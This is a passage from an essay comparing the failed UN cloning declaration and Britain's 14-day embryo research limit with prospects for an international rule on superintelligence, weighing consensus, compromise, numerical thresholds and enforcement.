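| 8 March 2005 | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

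In the second vote in the table, Belgium proposed only to quote a sentence against reproductive cloning that UNESCO's members had already accepted, yet 47 states voted against it. They can't have wanted to permit reproductive cloning. Presumably they feared that a text naming only one kind of cloning would seem to excuse the other. By then, states that agreed with the clause no longer trusted one another's intentions in using it.

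The final declaration asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, or that states should ban only the kinds that are. The American delegate welcomed the declaration as a call to ban all human cloning. Russia's delegate also voted for it in committee, but hoped that states would leave room for therapeutic cloning. The British delegate thought the wording could mean a total ban and refused to support it for that reason. South Korea objected that "human life" means different things in different cultures and religions.

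The UN declaration on cloning had the support of 84 of the 191 member states, or 44%. Its vague wording gained some votes and lost others. France and Germany, which had begun the process together, voted on opposite sides. Canada and Norway voted no even though both already prohibited every form of cloning. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a declaration without legal force, and Canada's regretted that the vote had deepened the divisions. The declaration did not change what states did. Britain, Belgium, China and Japan all announced that they would go on permitting or regulating research cloning.

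In the convergence view's terms, the default was no treaty, and each group had a defeater for the other's proposal. Britain preferred no treaty to a total ban. Costa Rica and the United States apparently preferred no treaty to a narrow ban, though they may have been holding out for something better. The votes don't show whether more patience would have helped. Finland's delegate thought the talks had drifted too far from their original purpose. But supporters of a total ban thought that purpose already assumed an answer about the embryo's moral status. Sandel makes the same kind of complaint about the abortion debate.

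Some governments also changed their positions. Spain, for example, sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration in 2005, after an election brought in a different government. The United States sought a total worldwide ban while its own Congress was deadlocked over the same question of scope, and it still has no federal law against cloning a child.

No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning by law, and the lack of a treaty has done little visible harm. This may reflect a strong shared norm, or only the fact that the technique is dangerous and difficult and hardly anyone wants it.

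### The Warnock Committee chooses a number

The British rule on embryo research began with a committee that the government appointed in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), had been born in 1978, and doctors now had spare embryos that they could study or throw away. According to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, the committee's members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian.

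The committee heard from people who thought an embryo had the same moral standing as any other human being, and from people who thought it was a collection of cells. It asked how people should treat the embryo and left aside whether the embryo was a person, as Chan (2018) explains in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. Its 1984 report gave the embryo a "special status" compatible with strictly controlled research, and recommended that nobody keep one alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

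It had two biological arguments for a 14-day limit. The nervous system begins to develop at about 17 days, so a limit a few days earlier would ensure that no embryo could feel pain. The primitive streak, a line of cells, appears at around day 15, and until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is not yet one definite individual. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979, when, according to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, keeping embryos alive at all was still hard and two weeks seemed more than enough.

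Neither argument would satisfy someone who thinks that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation. Chan adds that the arguments fail to show that anything morally decisive happens on day 15. Warnock openly defended the limit on practical grounds. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that a clear limit was necessary and "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can check a 14-day limit using the dates in a logbook, without needing an embryologist to identify the first sign of individuality.

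Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. In 1985 a private member's bill to outlaw the research passed its second reading in the House of Commons by a large majority, and it failed only because its supporters ran out of time. Scientists and patients spent the next five years campaigning for the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 then made it a crime to keep an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. It also set up a regulator to license and inspect every laboratory that uses human embryos.

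The limit spread widely. An American government panel endorsed it in 1994, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, and China and Japan follow it too. Chan finds some version of it in almost every country that specifically permits embryo research. Countries that forbid the research altogether, as Germany largely does, have no use for a limit, so the agreement was only among countries that had already decided to allow the research.

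### What happened when the limit began to cost something

For more than thirty years, nobody could break the 14-day rule because scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew embryos for 13 days and then stopped, citing the limit. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, whereas earlier the embryos would have died anyway.

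As far as anyone can tell, researchers have complied so far. *The beginning of becoming a human* notes that every published experiment reports when the team stopped, but a scientist who went on to day 20 would be unlikely to publish that. In July 2018 Chan warned that someone might soon announce the first baby with an edited genome only after it was born. Four months later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so, to general condemnation. Nearly all his colleagues accepted the norm he had broken, but they learned what he had done only after the babies were born.

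Once the limit began to hinder research, people asked for a new one. Scientists want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when many pregnancies fail and some congenital disorders begin. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a 28-day limit, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. The British regulator also recommended 28 days in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. A British public consultation with about 70 participants also favoured some extension, but the participants had spent days learning about the subject from experts, so their views may not match those of the wider public.

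The government has not acted to extend the limit. In July 2025 a health minister told Parliament that the department had no current plans to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In February 2026 the Nuffield Council announced a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people to discuss the rule, as part of a review it planned to complete in the autumn. In a Lords debate on 4 June, Ruth Deech, a former chair of the regulator, suggested giving ministers a simpler way to extend the limit. The government's spokeswoman replied that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session (Hansard, 2026).

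The 14-day rule is also hard to apply to a newer technology. Scientists can now grow models of embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, so there is no day of fertilisation to count from. Chan describes a further paradox, which is that finding out whether a model could develop into a human being would require letting it develop further than the limit is meant to allow. The Nuffield Council wants separate rules for these models. It warns that treating them as embryos would be disproportionate, and that a legal interpretation that does so has effectively halted the research in Australia.

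### Whether the 14-day limit was a consensus or a compromise

Chan calls the limit a compromise between groups with radically different views, which seems right about the choice of 14 days. People who thought the embryo was a person lost without finding reasons of their own to accept that number, and many of them still think the law permits killing. Those who thought it was a ball of cells accepted a restriction they saw no moral reason for, in return for permission to do research. Only people in between, who believe that an embryo gains moral standing gradually, could support something like the limit on principle.

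The scientists kept to the terms even after their position grew stronger, so this wasn't quite a truce either. By 2016 they had the technique, the support of many bioethicists and a good reason to continue. They stopped, asked Parliament to change the law, and have waited about ten years for an answer. Criminal penalties partly explain this for the British team, but the American team faced no such law and stopped too. Scientists may have feared a public backlash, which would make their restraint prudent rather than moral. Still, their conduct suggests that they accept a principle about who should set the limit, even if they disagree with the limit itself. This is closer to Rawls's constitutional consensus, in which people agree on procedures and little else.

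Chan thinks the exact day mattered less than having some limit, chosen after public moral argument and backed by inspections and serious penalties. That probably explains much of the rule's success in Britain. It can't be the whole explanation, because for three decades the people most likely to break the rule gave up nothing by following it. This gave the limit time to become familiar, and a generation of embryologists had trained under it before it restricted their work.

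Opponents of the research always feared that one concession would lead to another, and the proposals to extend the limit from 14 days to 28 give them some evidence. Chan answers that society may change a limit after considering what the change would allow, and that many changes in the law, such as votes for women, were improvements. But someone who accepted 14 days as a final settlement could feel cheated, and would have less reason to accept the next settlement.

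### How far the comparison reaches

The dispute over scope is the part of the cloning debate that most resembles the debate over superintelligence. Supporters of a permanent ban could oppose a conditional prohibition, as Costa Rica opposed the narrow treaty, because it appears to approve of building superintelligence once the conditions are met. Supporters of licensed building could reject the same prohibition, as Britain rejected the total ban, because it would deny them something they think beneficial. If both groups insisted on their first choices, they could end up with no rule even though both oppose an uncontrolled superintelligence. The 2025 statement, at thirty words, is less likely to fail this way than the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose 33 principles give a government many more reasons to vote no.

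Both cases also show that defaults tend to persist. At the UN the default was no treaty on cloning, and there is still none. Britain has had a 14-day limit on embryo research since 1990, and critics have not yet changed it. For superintelligence, the default in most of the world is that no special rule forbids it.

The 14-day limit is also a useful precedent for numerical thresholds, such as the cap on training runs in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. A threshold can work even if it is somewhat arbitrary, provided that inspectors can measure it. But embryologists took more than thirty years to reach the 14-day limit, while some existing models already exceed the proposed cap, so it would constrain developers from the first day. Better algorithms could also get around the cap, as stem-cell models got around the 14-day limit.

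The differences are larger, and most of them make agreement on superintelligence harder.

| | Cloned children | Embryos past 14 days | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a breach | Small: a few clients and notoriety | Knowledge, and perhaps better fertility treatment | Possibly vast profits and military power |
| Who could attempt it | Any skilled embryology team | Any skilled embryology team | A few companies and states, for now |
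| How others might notice | The child, or someone's boast | Records, inspections or a publication | Chips and power use, though not what they are for |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the child and the women involved | The embryo, if it has moral standing | Possibly everyone |

Fertility medicine is a large business. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing by the British regulator, reports that patients pay for 73% of British fertility treatment themselves. But clinics earn this money without cloning anyone or growing embryos for three weeks, so the bans cost them very little. Armies have never needed cloned children either. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would take away what the leading AI companies are trying to make.

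The smaller number of actors is the one difference that clearly favours an agreement on AI. Thousands of fertility clinics employ people who can handle human embryos, and an incubator fits on a bench. The largest AI training runs need expensive chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and two governments have power over most of the companies involved. States also have a stronger motive to agree than they had in 2003, when none of them feared that another country's cloned embryos would destroy it.

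Singapore's delegate argued in 2005 that on questions of values, no state should impose its views on others. Britain could permit research cloning and Costa Rica could forbid it without much effect on each other. Countries always had the option of setting their own rules, and in practice they did. A norm about embryos can also survive a few breaches. He Jiankui's experiment put the children at risk, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the rule against such experiments is still in place. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents fear, one country's decision to build it would endanger the others, and a rule against it could not survive a few breaches.

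The dispute over research cloning eased after scientists found an alternative, though neither side had persuaded the other. In 2006 and 2007, teams in Japan and the United States learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using an egg or an embryo. Many laboratories lost interest in cloning, and governments could avoid a question they had never answered. Narrower AI tools might offer a similar alternative to people who want superintelligence for its cures, but they would do less for a government that wants it in order to be stronger than its rivals.
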